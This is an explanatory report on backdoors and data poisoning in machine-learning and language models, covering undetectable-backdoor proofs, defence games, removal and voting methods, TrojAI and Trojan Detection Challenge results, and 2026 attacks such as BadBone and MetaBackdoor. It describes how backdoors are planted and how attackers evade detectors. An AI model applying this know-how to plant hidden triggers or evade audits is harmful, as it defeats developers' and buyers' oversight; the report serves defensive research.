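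Forethought, a research organisation, warns in a rough note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), that an attacker with access to a half-trained model might use it to design innocent-looking data that pushes that particular model towards a secret loyalty. Forethought suggests that developers accept data generated midway through training only if somebody has tracked and vetted its origin. It also suggests that they keep a tamper-proof log of all training data, so that auditors can use the data after training. It doubts that audits of the finished model will be reliable enough without those records.

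Phantom Transfer weakens the rule about relatives, since data from a Gemma model changed models from other companies. A developer would therefore have to record and test every model that supplies training text. Testing the model alone may not be enough. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the teacher was an ordinary model instructed to love dolphins, and an auditor who tested it without that instruction would have found nothing wrong. The developer therefore has to record each model's instructions as well as its name.

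Better detection may reduce the reliance on records. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, from October 2026, tries to detect subliminal learning when the trait is unknown, and describes earlier work that looks for a signal in a data set's average internal representation instead of in single examples. Other researchers are working on training methods that limit the effect of poison. For now, a developer who buys synthetic data depends largely on the supplier's account of how it was made. Methods for proving that a model was trained on declared data don't verify how someone else produced that data.

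## The case that no check can certify a model

Researchers who hold the third view argue that some corruption would escape even if developers built better detectors, re-ran more of the training or filtered data more strictly. Their strongest evidence is the mathematical result that an attacker can build certain backdoors so that anyone able to find them could also break widely used cryptography. In that case, a clean result can never certify a model, and trying to remove or contain corruption makes more sense than looking for it.

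Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagined a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on applications the bank kept back for testing. But the company has built it so that anyone with a secret key can change a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, and be sure of approval. The company could sell this service to applicants. The researchers asked whether the bank could ever detect this.

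### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training procedures. An honest one produces a classifier $h$. The attacker's produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key, which turns any input into a very similar input that $\tilde h$ puts in the opposite class. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $T$, the difference

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=\text{"corrupted"}]-\Pr[T(h)=\text{"corrupted"}]\big|$$

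is negligible, so that the test flags honest and corrupted classifiers equally often. "Efficient" rules out tests whose running time grows explosively with the size of the problem. An unlimited computer might still find the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a result for tests with black-box access that applies to any classifier. They also proved a much stronger result for tests with white-box access, but it covers only a few simple kinds of network.

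### A backdoor that needs a signature

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which developers also use to show that a model file is genuine. The attacker treats part of each input as a message $m$ and the rest as a possible signature $\sigma$, and adds a signature check to the classifier. With the two classes written as $1$ and $-1$,

$$\tilde h(m,\sigma)=\begin{cases}-h(m,\sigma) & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature for } m\\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

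The network contains only the public key. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find a single input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ, even by reading the weights, so no efficient form of trigger reconstruction could succeed. A bank employee who found one doctored application couldn't use it to make another.

However, this construction doesn't hide the signature check itself. An inspector with the weights might notice that part of the network does something unrelated to loans, even though the inspector could never activate it. For some signature schemes, the check fits into a network four layers deep, so adding it to a deeper network doesn't increase the number of layers. Goldwasser and colleagues think an attacker might be able to disguise the check as well, but they didn't prove this.

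Fine-tuning may not help either. The researchers showed how to convert any network into a somewhat larger one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in that weight alone would affect the error. The converted network has enough redundancy to cancel any such change, so these effects are all zero and the weights stay the same. A customer who fine-tuned such a network would notice that it learned nothing. But most natural versions of the signature check already resist gradient descent, so an attacker could presumably leave the rest of the network free to learn.

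### A backdoor in the random numbers

The main white-box result concerns a method called random Fourier features, which trains a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The vectors $g_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ are random and stay fixed. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker follows this procedure exactly, on the customer's own data, but cheats when drawing the random numbers. They choose a secret vector $k$ and draw each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle:

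$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot(x+k)+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

Anyone who knew $k$ could spot the pattern immediately. Without $k$, distinguishing the attacker's numbers from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as a known problem about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same kind of problem as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, but nobody has found an efficient solution. If it is hard, no efficient detector can find the backdoor, even with the weights and the training data. A similar construction for another one-layer network relies on a different assumption.

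This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $k$, and then use it on any other input.

The backdoor also exposes a gap in methods for verifying training. A company could plant it through the random numbers used in training and still give a valid proof that it ran the right algorithm on the right data. The verifier therefore has to check the random numbers too. Choi and colleagues' scheme would do this, since it computes the random seed from the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them together so that one honest server is enough. They expect this to work when the company provides only computing power, but it is much harder when the customer also relies on the company's expertise. A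 good enough record of the training could therefore rule out the backdoor, even though it is undetectable in the finished model.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Even if nobody can find the trigger in advance, a defender might recognise it when an attacker uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this possibility as a game:

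1. The attacker chooses a range of ordinary inputs and an original function $f$, which answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs, $x^*$, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a corrupted function $f^*$, which must differ from $f$ on $x^*$ but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

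The defender can read the whole function, and would win half the time by guessing. Choosing the trigger at random makes the game fairer to the defender than real life, where attackers choose their own triggers. Christiano and colleagues needed this rule because an attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an $f$ with a backdoor and remove it to produce $f^*$. The defender then couldn't tell which of the two was the original.

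How often a defender with unlimited computing power fails depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. If the VC dimension is $d$, the best defender fails with a probability roughly proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to a maximum of one half, which is the failure rate of guessing.

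The defender can do this by learning a replacement for the suspect function. They collect the function's answers on a random sample of ordinary inputs and use them to predict its answer on the input they were given. Because $f^*$ hardly ever differs from $f$, a small enough sample will probably contain no corrupted answers, and the prediction will match $f$. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes the majority prediction, and rejects the input if that prediction differs from the suspect function's answer. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $d$ is 1,000. With samples of about 200,000 inputs, each sample has at most a one in five chance of including a corrupted answer. With enough repetitions, the defender's overall chance of failure is about 1.5 per cent, according to the proof.

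A rarer trigger makes the defender's task easier, but the result doesn't provide a practical defence for large networks. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with the number of weights, so the defender would need enormous samples, and the exact method takes exponential time. An efficient version exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples.

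Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for functions in general. The proof uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can efficiently work out which of several equivalent programs it came from. The attacker takes a function whose answers look random, flips its answer on one input, $x^*$, and obfuscates the result. Even a defender who has the complete program and $x^*$ can't do meaningfully better than guessing whether the answer was flipped.

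Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. If the inputs are random strings of bits, only about one in a million reaches any particular leaf 20 tests deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore needs a deep leaf, in either the original tree or the corrupted one. A tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most about 0.1 per cent of random inputs to leaves at that depth or deeper, so the defender can reject any input that takes too many tests. Christiano and colleagues would like to find similar defences for neural networks, which would examine how a model reached its answer instead of training a replacement.

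### How far the theorems reach

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can find certain backdoors in classifiers. Efficient inspection of a finished model therefore can't reliably certify that it is free of backdoors. This result is narrower than their paper's conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", because a detector could still catch nearly all of the backdoors that attackers plant in practice.

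The attacker in these proofs also has more control than many real ones. They have to add a signature check to the network for the signature construction, or choose its random numbers for the white-box construction. Somebody who publishes poisoned web pages can do neither. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) says that data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in its sense, because of the traces that Tran and colleagues found with spectral signatures. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like their obfuscated function, although they find it plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

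TrojAI's experiments provide some evidence on ordinary backdoors in language models. Reese and colleagues report that the best linear probe for each backdoor had an AUC of 0.935 on average. The average was 0.998 when the training examples put the attacker's text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later. The probes were trained on triggered examples, which a defender would rarely have. But they show that the backdoors left a signal that a very simple test could detect, whereas no efficient test can find a useful signal in the obfuscated function.

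The white-box construction also differs greatly from current models. Its hidden weights stay fixed after the attacker samples them, whereas developers of modern networks train every layer. The 2022 paper calls the construction a proof of concept and leaves open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive normal training.

Both sets of proofs concern classifiers, but the signature idea would carry over to language models. A prompt has room for a message and a signature, and a corrupted coding agent could obey any command with a valid signature. The attacker would have to fit the signature check into the model, which would take far more than the seven neurons of a Lazarus edit. Attackers who can edit weights also have simpler ways to defeat a search for trigger strings. Reese and colleagues describe work by Grimes and others in which a topic, such as computer science, triggered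 the model to drop its safety restrictions.

The theorems therefore matter most to a buyer who receives a finished model from a supplier they don't trust. A developer is in a better position because it can keep records that the proofs assume the defender doesn't have. Christiano and colleagues similarly note that, in their own construction, a defender who had the original secret key from which the attacker built the function could easily find the trigger.

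### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

A buyer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their starting point is a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks for the sum of the two answers. The $u$ cancels out. Each of the three requests has a 15 per cent chance of going wrong, so the result is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

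Goldwasser and colleagues do something similar for a model that predicts a number, when the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. To get an answer for an input $x^*$ that an attacker may have chosen, the defender never asks the model about $x^*$. They pick two random inputs on a straight line through it, at distances $t$ and $t'$ in the same direction, and extrapolate from the model's answers $y$ and $y'$:

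$$y^*=\frac{t'y-ty'}{t'-t}$$

If the model outputs 14 at distance 2 and 16 at distance 3, the estimate for $x^*$ is $(3\times14-2\times16)/1=10$. A backdoor that made the model output 500 at $x^*$ would have no effect on this estimate. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, in case some of the random inputs also have corrupted outputs. The defender needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables.

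The method magnifies small errors. The defender must choose the two points so that each, taken alone, is a typical random input. In a ball with 100 dimensions, half of all points lie in the outer 0.7 per cent of the radius. If $x^*$ is at the centre, the two points will usually be far from it and close to each other, so extrapolation turns a small error in either answer into a large one. With 100 input variables, the basic method needs a model accurate to within 1/2,000 on most inputs to guarantee an answer within 1 of the correct value. A refined version reduces the magnification and stops the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, provided the noise in the true data isn't malicious.

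For polynomials of degree $d$ in $n$ variables, the defender queries $d+1$ points on a line, and errors can grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$. With 100 variables and degree 3, that is more than 700 million, ignoring constant factors.

The third class is Fourier-heavy functions, which take yes-or-no inputs. If the inputs are written as $1$ and $-1$, any function of them is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. The function is Fourier-heavy if no nonzero weight is small. Decision trees of limited depth are an example. A backdoor that changes few answers can't shift any weight by much, so the large weights stay large. The defender queries the suspect model to find which products have large weights, then estimates those weights from trusted examples. Any accurate suspect model leads to the same list of products, so the attacker has no influence over the new model. For some of these functions,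 this takes much less computing than the best known ways of learning a model from scratch.

These guarantees hold even for undetectable backdoors because they depend on the real-world relationship the model is meant to learn, not on the model's internal workings. The defender has to check that the model is accurate on average, which takes only a few labelled examples, and generally has to assume that the true relationship belongs to a particular class, such as linear functions or low-degree polynomials. The proofs also require uniformly distributed inputs. Nobody would expect the relationship between a photograph and its label, or between a prompt and a good answer, to be that simple. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

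Randomised smoothing, an older idea, needs fewer assumptions but gives weaker protection. The defender adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's answers. The 2022 paper proved that this can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change that activates it. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. They can also corrupt the answers for every input near their target, so that the average is wrong too. The 2024 method avoids this by querying random inputs that are usually far from the target.

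### Outvoting the poison

A developer who controls training can get a guarantee against a limited amount of poisoned data. The developer uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of, say, 100 parts, trains a separate sub-model on each part, and has the sub-models vote on every answer. Each example an attacker adds can then influence only one sub-model. Christiano and colleagues trace this use of voting to work by Levine and Feizi in 2020.

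Suppose 70 sub-models vote for one answer and 30 for another. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one vote from the majority to the minority, so the answer is safe from $k$ added examples as long as

$$70-k>30+k$$

This holds for up to 19 examples. With 20, the vote could tie at 50 each, and the answer would then survive only if the rule for ties favours it. The developer should count replacing an existing example as two changes, because the new version may hash to a different part and so affect a second sub-model.

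Even a unanimous vote of 100 sub-models guarantees safety against only 49 added documents, far below the 250 that were enough to backdoor the models in Souly and colleagues' experiments. To cover 250, the developer would need at least 501 sub-models if they all agreed, or 1,251 if about 70 per cent did. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters and about 260 billion tokens of training text. Dividing that text among 1,251 sub-models would give each about 208 million tokens. At the same ratio of text to parameters, each sub-model would have only about 10 million parameters. The developer would have replaced one capable model with many very weak ones, and would have to run all of them for every answer.

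Voting probably protects better than its guarantee, which assumes that a single document can change a sub-model's vote. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were not enough to plant a backdoor. If that held for each sub-model, an attacker would need more than 2,100 documents to change the 21 votes needed to overturn a 70 to 30 majority. But nobody tested that for models this small.

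Voting is also easier to apply to a classifier, which chooses among a few labels, than to a chatbot, where many different replies may be equally good. And it doesn't protect against an insider who can alter the sub-models or the code that trains them.

### What TrojAI's repairs achieved

TrojAI tested methods without such guarantees on models that its organisers had corrupted. To score them, the programme used a measure called fidelity, which combines the fall in attack success rate (ASR) with the accuracy that the model keeps:

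$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1. A method that did nothing would therefore score 1 on every clean model and 0 on every corrupted one, and would average 0.5 on an even mixture.

The table shows results for image classifiers in the June 2024 round. SRI's method compares a network's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures. One version rejects suspicious pictures, and the other corrects the activity so that the network gives the right answer.

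| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of corrupted models on clean pictures | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing some of the weights (pruning) | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| SRI, rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| SRI, correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Reese and colleagues give the last fidelity score as 0.94 in the text and 0.97 in a table, but 0.94 fits the other figures better. Pruning greatly reduced the attack, but it damaged clean models so much that its overall score was hardly better than doing nothing.

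SRI's result is impressive, but its method used triggered pictures, which a defender facing an unknown attack would not have. The team trained the method on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them corrupted with patch triggers, and used up to 20 triggered pictures from each corrupted one. The method also performed worse when the reference pictures came from a different source. In a separate test, attack success rose from 18 to 29 per cent and accuracy on clean pictures fell from about 97 to 90 per cent.

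Other teams tried to purify the input. A group at Boston University blurred pictures or filtered out fine detail, because many image triggers have sharp edges that smoothing weakens. Others retrained the model. SEAM, from a team led by the company Peraton, first trains a model on random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then restores the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Distillation uses one network to teach another on clean data, and one such method needed only 5 per cent of the clean training set. SEAM and distillation fit the hand-washing idea well because the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. However, Reese and colleagues' chapter on mitigation gives no attack success rates or accuracy losses for blurring, fine-tuning or distillation, so they can't be compared with the methods in the table.

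Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on TrojAI's leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and its repaired models still did what the attacker wanted on 66 per cent of triggered inputs. They scored 58 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Another entry reduced attack success to about 41 per cent, but its models scored only 25 per cent on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options.

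Calculating fidelity also requires the trigger, which the organisers had because they had planted it. A defender who retrains a suspect model without knowing the trigger can measure how much accuracy the model lost but can't tell whether the backdoor is gone. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem, and that a repaired model may still have weaknesses. A defender who deploys such a model anyway can limit the harm by restricting which files, tools and networks it can reach and by requiring a person to approve its most consequential actions.

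## Do detectors work on attacks they were not built for?

Several detectors for finished models have scored above 0.9 in tests, which is the best evidence that inspection can find corruption. But their builders usually had examples of the attack to learn from, which a buyer facing a real attacker does not have. The attacker may also be informed, meaning they know which checks the defender will run and can keep adjusting a model until it passes them.

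### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI ran in rounds, each devoted to one kind of model. Over the programme, the organisers trained 19,264 models and corrupted about half of them. In each round they published some models, labelled as clean or corrupted, so that teams could develop detectors, and usually withheld two more sets for testing.

The teams never received the withheld models. They sent NIST their detector as a self-contained program, NIST ran it on a machine cut off from the internet, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. Reese and colleagues explain that a team with access to the test models could have solved some cases by human inspection, but the aim was to develop automatic tools. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could tune a detector to the first withheld set by trial and error. NIST used the second set to check for this.

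The main score was at first cross-entropy. If a detector gives a probability $p$ that a model is corrupted, and $y$ is 1 for a corrupted model and 0 for a clean one, the penalty is

$$-\big[\,y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

averaged over all the models. Answering 0.5 every time costs 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half of that. Confident mistakes are expensive. Giving a clean model a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3, and 0.999 costs 6.9. Teams therefore put a lot of work into adjusting their probabilities, which didn't help them tell clean models from corrupted ones. In a round on malware detectors for PDF files, one team got the lowest cross-entropy by allowing its detector only two possible answers. Another submission ranked the models better but had a worse cross-entropy.

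The programme later made AUC its main score. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models, not on how its probabilities are scaled. However, a high AUC can overstate how well a detector would work in use. If the scores of clean and corrupted models both follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 catches only about 57 per cent of corrupted models at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

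The table shows the highest AUC that any of three teams reached with trigger reconstruction. The last two rows instead cover detectors of all kinds.

| Type of model | Round | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 to February 2021 (four rounds) | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Text classifiers (positive or negative) | March and April 2021 | 0.95, 0.94 |
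| Other text tasks | May 2021 to January 2022 (three rounds) | 0.92 in each |
| Object detectors | August 2022, February 2023 | 0.96, 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | July and August 2023 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic monitors | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |
| Windows malware detectors | August 2024 | 0.72 (average of five selected detectors) |
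| Large language models | October 2024 | below 0.6 |

The two rounds on language models gave very different results. The perfect score in April came from only 12 withheld models, but it was probably not luck, since a detector that guessed would rank six clean and six corrupted models perfectly once in 924 tries. However, the backdoors were easy to find because each linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. A corrupted model given the word "mercury" would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" by itself.

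The organisers then moved to backdoors that change the meaning of an answer. In one example, the model answers the user's question correctly, then shifts to advertising an invented product, with new wording each time. In October, on 136 withheld models, detectors scored below 0.6, and their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than they would have got by answering 0.5 every time.

### From one round to the next

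NIST also tested directly whether detectors worked on other attacks. Teams had submitted detectors in three rounds of image classifiers, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and NIST ran each round's detectors on the models from the other two. The best August detectors worked a little on December's models, but none of the December detectors did well on February's.

Results were better when newer detectors were tested on older models. One team's February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. Reese and colleagues count this as a success, because the team's detectors became more general with each round. But the team had competed in the earlier rounds, so its progress suggests that a detector can learn to handle several known attacks at once. That is useful, but the December detectors had the harder task of handling an attack that didn't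 exist when their developers built them. When NIST tried to repeat the comparison on the September 2022 models, the old detectors couldn't load them because a software library had changed.

Changing the kind of model caused a larger drop. The Purdue and Massachusetts team adapted six scanners built for image classifiers to work on object detectors and tried them on 594 models. The adapted scanners were right about 61 per cent of the time on average, compared with 94 per cent for the scanner the team had designed for object detectors.

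Detectors often did better on the published models than on the withheld ones, so they had partly memorised their training examples. There was less evidence of cheating by trial and error, since detectors didn't do noticeably better on the first withheld set than on the second.

Even within a round, detectors with a good average score could do badly on particular kinds of trigger, and an attacker who knew which ones could use them. NIST analysed which models the stronger detectors in each round got wrong. In the January 2022 round, on models that summarise text, the selected detectors had an average AUC of 0.88. Their accuracy was 86 per cent on most models but only 32 per cent on those with one kind of phrase as the trigger. In the May 2021 round, one kind of single-word trigger lowered accuracy from 90 to 47 per cent.

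The weak points were also hard to predict. In September 2022, models with photographic filters as triggers were easier to catch than models with small patches, even though filters should defeat a search for patches. There may be many other weak points, because NIST's analysts could examine only a tiny part of the range of possible models. In one round, they had about 300 models to represent some 900 million combinations of settings.

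### Settings, combinations and weak backdoors

An inspector who meets a new kind of model has to retrain the detector and choose its settings without knowing the right answers. NIST tested how much these choices matter by taking a detector with an AUC of 0.987 on object-detection models and varying its six retraining settings one at a time. Some values of one setting, the learning rate, reversed the detector's classification of a model. These values overlapped heavily with those that gave correct classifications, so there was no clearly safe range to recommend. Reese and colleagues describe the reversals as almost random.

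Combining detectors helped. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best submission from each of the first 11 rounds and trained decision trees to merge their scores. The merged detector had a lower cross-entropy than the best single submission in ten of the 11 rounds, and the average fell from 0.28 to 0.20. However, the researchers trained the trees on four fifths of a round's test models and tested them on the remaining fifth, so the training data included examples of the same attacks. Part of the gain may have come from better-calibrated probabilities, which lower cross-entropy.

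An attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly doesn't need it to work every time, so it matters whether detectors can find unreliable backdoors. TrojAI's results on this are mixed. In the round on text summaries, detectors correctly identified 90 per cent of the models whose backdoors worked almost perfectly and 72 per cent of the other corrupted ones. In a September 2024 round on game-playing agents, they identified 85 per cent of the agents whose backdoors always worked and 89 per cent of the other corrupted ones, although a gap that small could be chance. TrojAI left models out of a round if they missed its accuracy standards, so weak backdoors may have been rarer in its tests than in practice.

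### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

TrojAI's organisers chose attacks to cover many possibilities, whereas a 2022 contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference invited people to defeat specific detectors (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*). In one track, entrants received the clean networks, a list of backdoors to plant and the names of the detectors to evade. They submitted 200 corrupted networks that read handwritten digits. Each backdoor had to work on more than 97 per cent of triggered images, so entrants couldn't evade detection by planting a weak one.

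Other entrants built detectors. The corrupted networks in their main track were already harder than usual to detect, because the organisers had trained them to resemble clean ones. For the final round, the organisers made a new set of networks using an attack from the evasion track, and the detector builders tried to find the corrupted ones. Mazeika and colleagues call this attack the winning method, but it came from the second-place team.

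| Corrupted networks | Best of three existing detectors | Best new detector from entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoors, digits | 0.94 | not part of the contest |
| Organisers' hard-to-detect backdoors, digits | 0.74 | not part of the contest |
| Organisers' hard-to-detect backdoors, four image collections | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Second-placed evasion entry | 0.53 | not part of the contest |
| Final round, made with the same method | 0.60 | 1.00 |

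The three existing detectors varied between rows, so the last two rows can differ. The first-placed evasion entry lowered the best existing score to 0.49. This slightly overstates the attackers' success, because the scoring rewarded them for pushing two of the detectors below 0.5. A defender who noticed this could have reversed those detectors' verdicts and done better than chance. But Meta Neural Trojan Detection performed at chance level, even though the organisers had trained it on networks from the same entry.

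Mazeika and colleagues conclude that new detectors may still catch an attack that evades existing ones. They also suggest it may be hard to plant a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights, since some of the best new detectors examined the weights directly. One entrant did very well with simple summaries of each layer. These results don't conflict with the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, because the entrants used ordinary training, not cryptography.

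The contest is weaker evidence for inspection if the new detectors are judged under the conditions a buyer would face. The new detectors that examined weights needed labelled examples, which a buyer can't have for an attack nobody has seen before. The existing detectors' score of 0.60 is a better guide to how well detectors work when a new attack first appears. The perfect scores show that defenders can catch up quickly once they have samples, at least with small image networks.

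The entrants were also much better at detecting a backdoor than at locating its trigger. In a separate track, they had to mark where the trigger sat in the picture. The organisers scored them by dividing the overlap between the marked and true regions by the total area the two covered. The winner scored 28 per cent, compared with under 7 per cent for existing methods. An inspector with that detector could say that a network was probably corrupted, but would often have only a poor reconstruction of the trigger as proof.

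The contest ran again in 2023. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT's developers used hidden sentences from that year's contest data in some of their own corrupted language models.

### Two attacks from 2026

Both BadBone and MetaBackdoor put part of the trigger somewhere that most detectors don't look.

*BadBone* (2026) describes a backdoor in backbone models, the large pre-trained image models that companies download and adapt to their own tasks. The backdoor works only after a company adapts the model with a lightweight technique called prompt learning, and only on images that contain the attacker's trigger. Before adaptation, the trigger worked 0.10 per cent of the time in one test, the same rate as in a clean model. After adaptation, it worked close to 99 per cent of the time on standard image tests.

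According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, researchers tried six published defences, and most of the corrupted models passed as clean. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which both scan for triggers, classified all six corrupted models as clean. Meta Neural Trojan Detection caught the larger models with high probability but missed most of the smaller family. CLP, a repair method, suppressed the backdoor but damaged the models too badly to be useful. Another repair method, D-BR, did not remove it.

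These scans checked the model as the supplier delivered it, when half of the trigger was missing. The obvious response is to scan again after adapting the model, and the researchers suggest tests that vary the two conditions separately. The attack also works only if the customer uses prompt learning and follows the supplier's advice on matching the model's labels to the new task. Help Net Security reports no known case outside the laboratory.

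*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a language model misbehave when its input reaches a certain length, whatever the words are. Researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo tested three representative defences, and all three either failed or caught the attack by accident, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*. Fine-tuning on clean data didn't reliably remove the backdoor, which still worked about 40 per cent of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

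A defender who has heard of MetaBackdoor can test for it by asking the same question at different lengths and comparing the answers. The 2022 contest showed the same pattern, with a new attack that got past the old tools but was easy to find once defenders knew what to look for. But one version of MetaBackdoor needs both a certain length and a particular piece of text. Varying the length alone wouldn't expose that version, and searching for the text would fail if the test prompts were the wrong length.

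### The case for inspecting anyway

People who favour inspection can still argue that detectors are worth running. A detector that an expert can evade still stops attackers who don't know about it or lack the skill to evade it. It also adds to an attacker's work. BadBone's designers had to guess what the customer would use the model for, and a bad guess in one test left the adapted model almost useless at its real job, which would have made the customer suspicious. But the entrants in the 2022 contest evaded the detectors with backdoors that worked more than 97 per cent of the time, so on small networks evasion didn't make the backdoors less effective.

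A defender can also keep the detector secret, like a data filter, so that an attacker must guess whether a model will pass. Outsiders could still evaluate it through a server like TrojAI's, which let NIST score a program on hidden models without publishing how the program worked. The operator would also have to limit submissions, because a public scanning service that gave unlimited verdicts would let an attacker revise a model until it passed.

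The third reply is to combine detectors, as the Johns Hopkins researchers did. If three detectors each miss 30 per cent of corrupted models and their mistakes are independent, only 2.7 per cent of corrupted models will get past all three. In practice, detectors often make the same mistakes. Neural Cleanse and ABS both search for a trigger in the input, and both missed every BadBone model. Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which works differently, caught some of them, so a defender gains more from combining detectors that rely on different assumptions than from using several of the same type. Combining detectors also produces more false alarms. Three independent detectors that each wrongly flag 5 per cent of clean models will together flag about 14 per cent.

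### A trial that could settle it

A large enough experiment could resolve much of this factual disagreement. Defenders would submit finished detectors to an independent body, which would then ask skilled attackers to corrupt models of current size. The attackers would know which detectors they faced. The body would mix the corrupted models with clean ones, including some with harmless oddities, and run each detector once. It would then publish how often each detector missed each type of attack and how often it flagged a clean model.

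Earlier tests each had only some of these features. TrojAI's models were hidden, but its largest had 9 billion parameters. The 2022 contest had informed attackers but used small image networks. The sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues had a well-prepared red team but only five models in the main round.

The main practical difficulty is the number of models needed for testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of clean models, the body would have to test it on about 300 clean models and get no false alarms. To show that the detector misses fewer than 10 per cent of one type of attack, the body would have to test it on about 30 models corrupted in that way and get no misses.

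Nobody is going to train hundreds of frontier models from scratch for this trial. The body could fine-tune them from a few existing models, but a shared ancestor would make corruption easier to detect, as it did when TrojAI built its language models this way. The trial would therefore have to report separate results for inspectors who have the original model and those who don't.

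## What does a passed or failed check mean?

A trial can measure a detector's error rates on models that the organisers already know to be corrupted or clean. A buyer wants to know how likely a particular model is to be corrupted, given the detector's verdict. That probability depends on both the error rates and the base rate, the share of corrupted models among those the buyer might have received.

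Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of corrupted models and 5 per cent of clean ones. If 10 out of 10,000 models are corrupted, it would flag nine of those and about 500 clean ones, so only about 1.8 per cent of the flagged models would be corrupted. If half of the 10,000 were corrupted, it would flag 4,500 corrupted models and 250 clean ones, so about 95 per cent of the flagged models would be corrupted.

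If $\pi$ is the base rate, $d$ the share of corrupted models that the detector catches and $f$ its false positive rate, then

$$P(\text{corrupted}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{d\pi}{d\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this formula, and the matching one for a pass, to the same detector.

| Base rate | Chance that a flagged model is corrupted | Chance that a passed model is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
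| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 9.5% |

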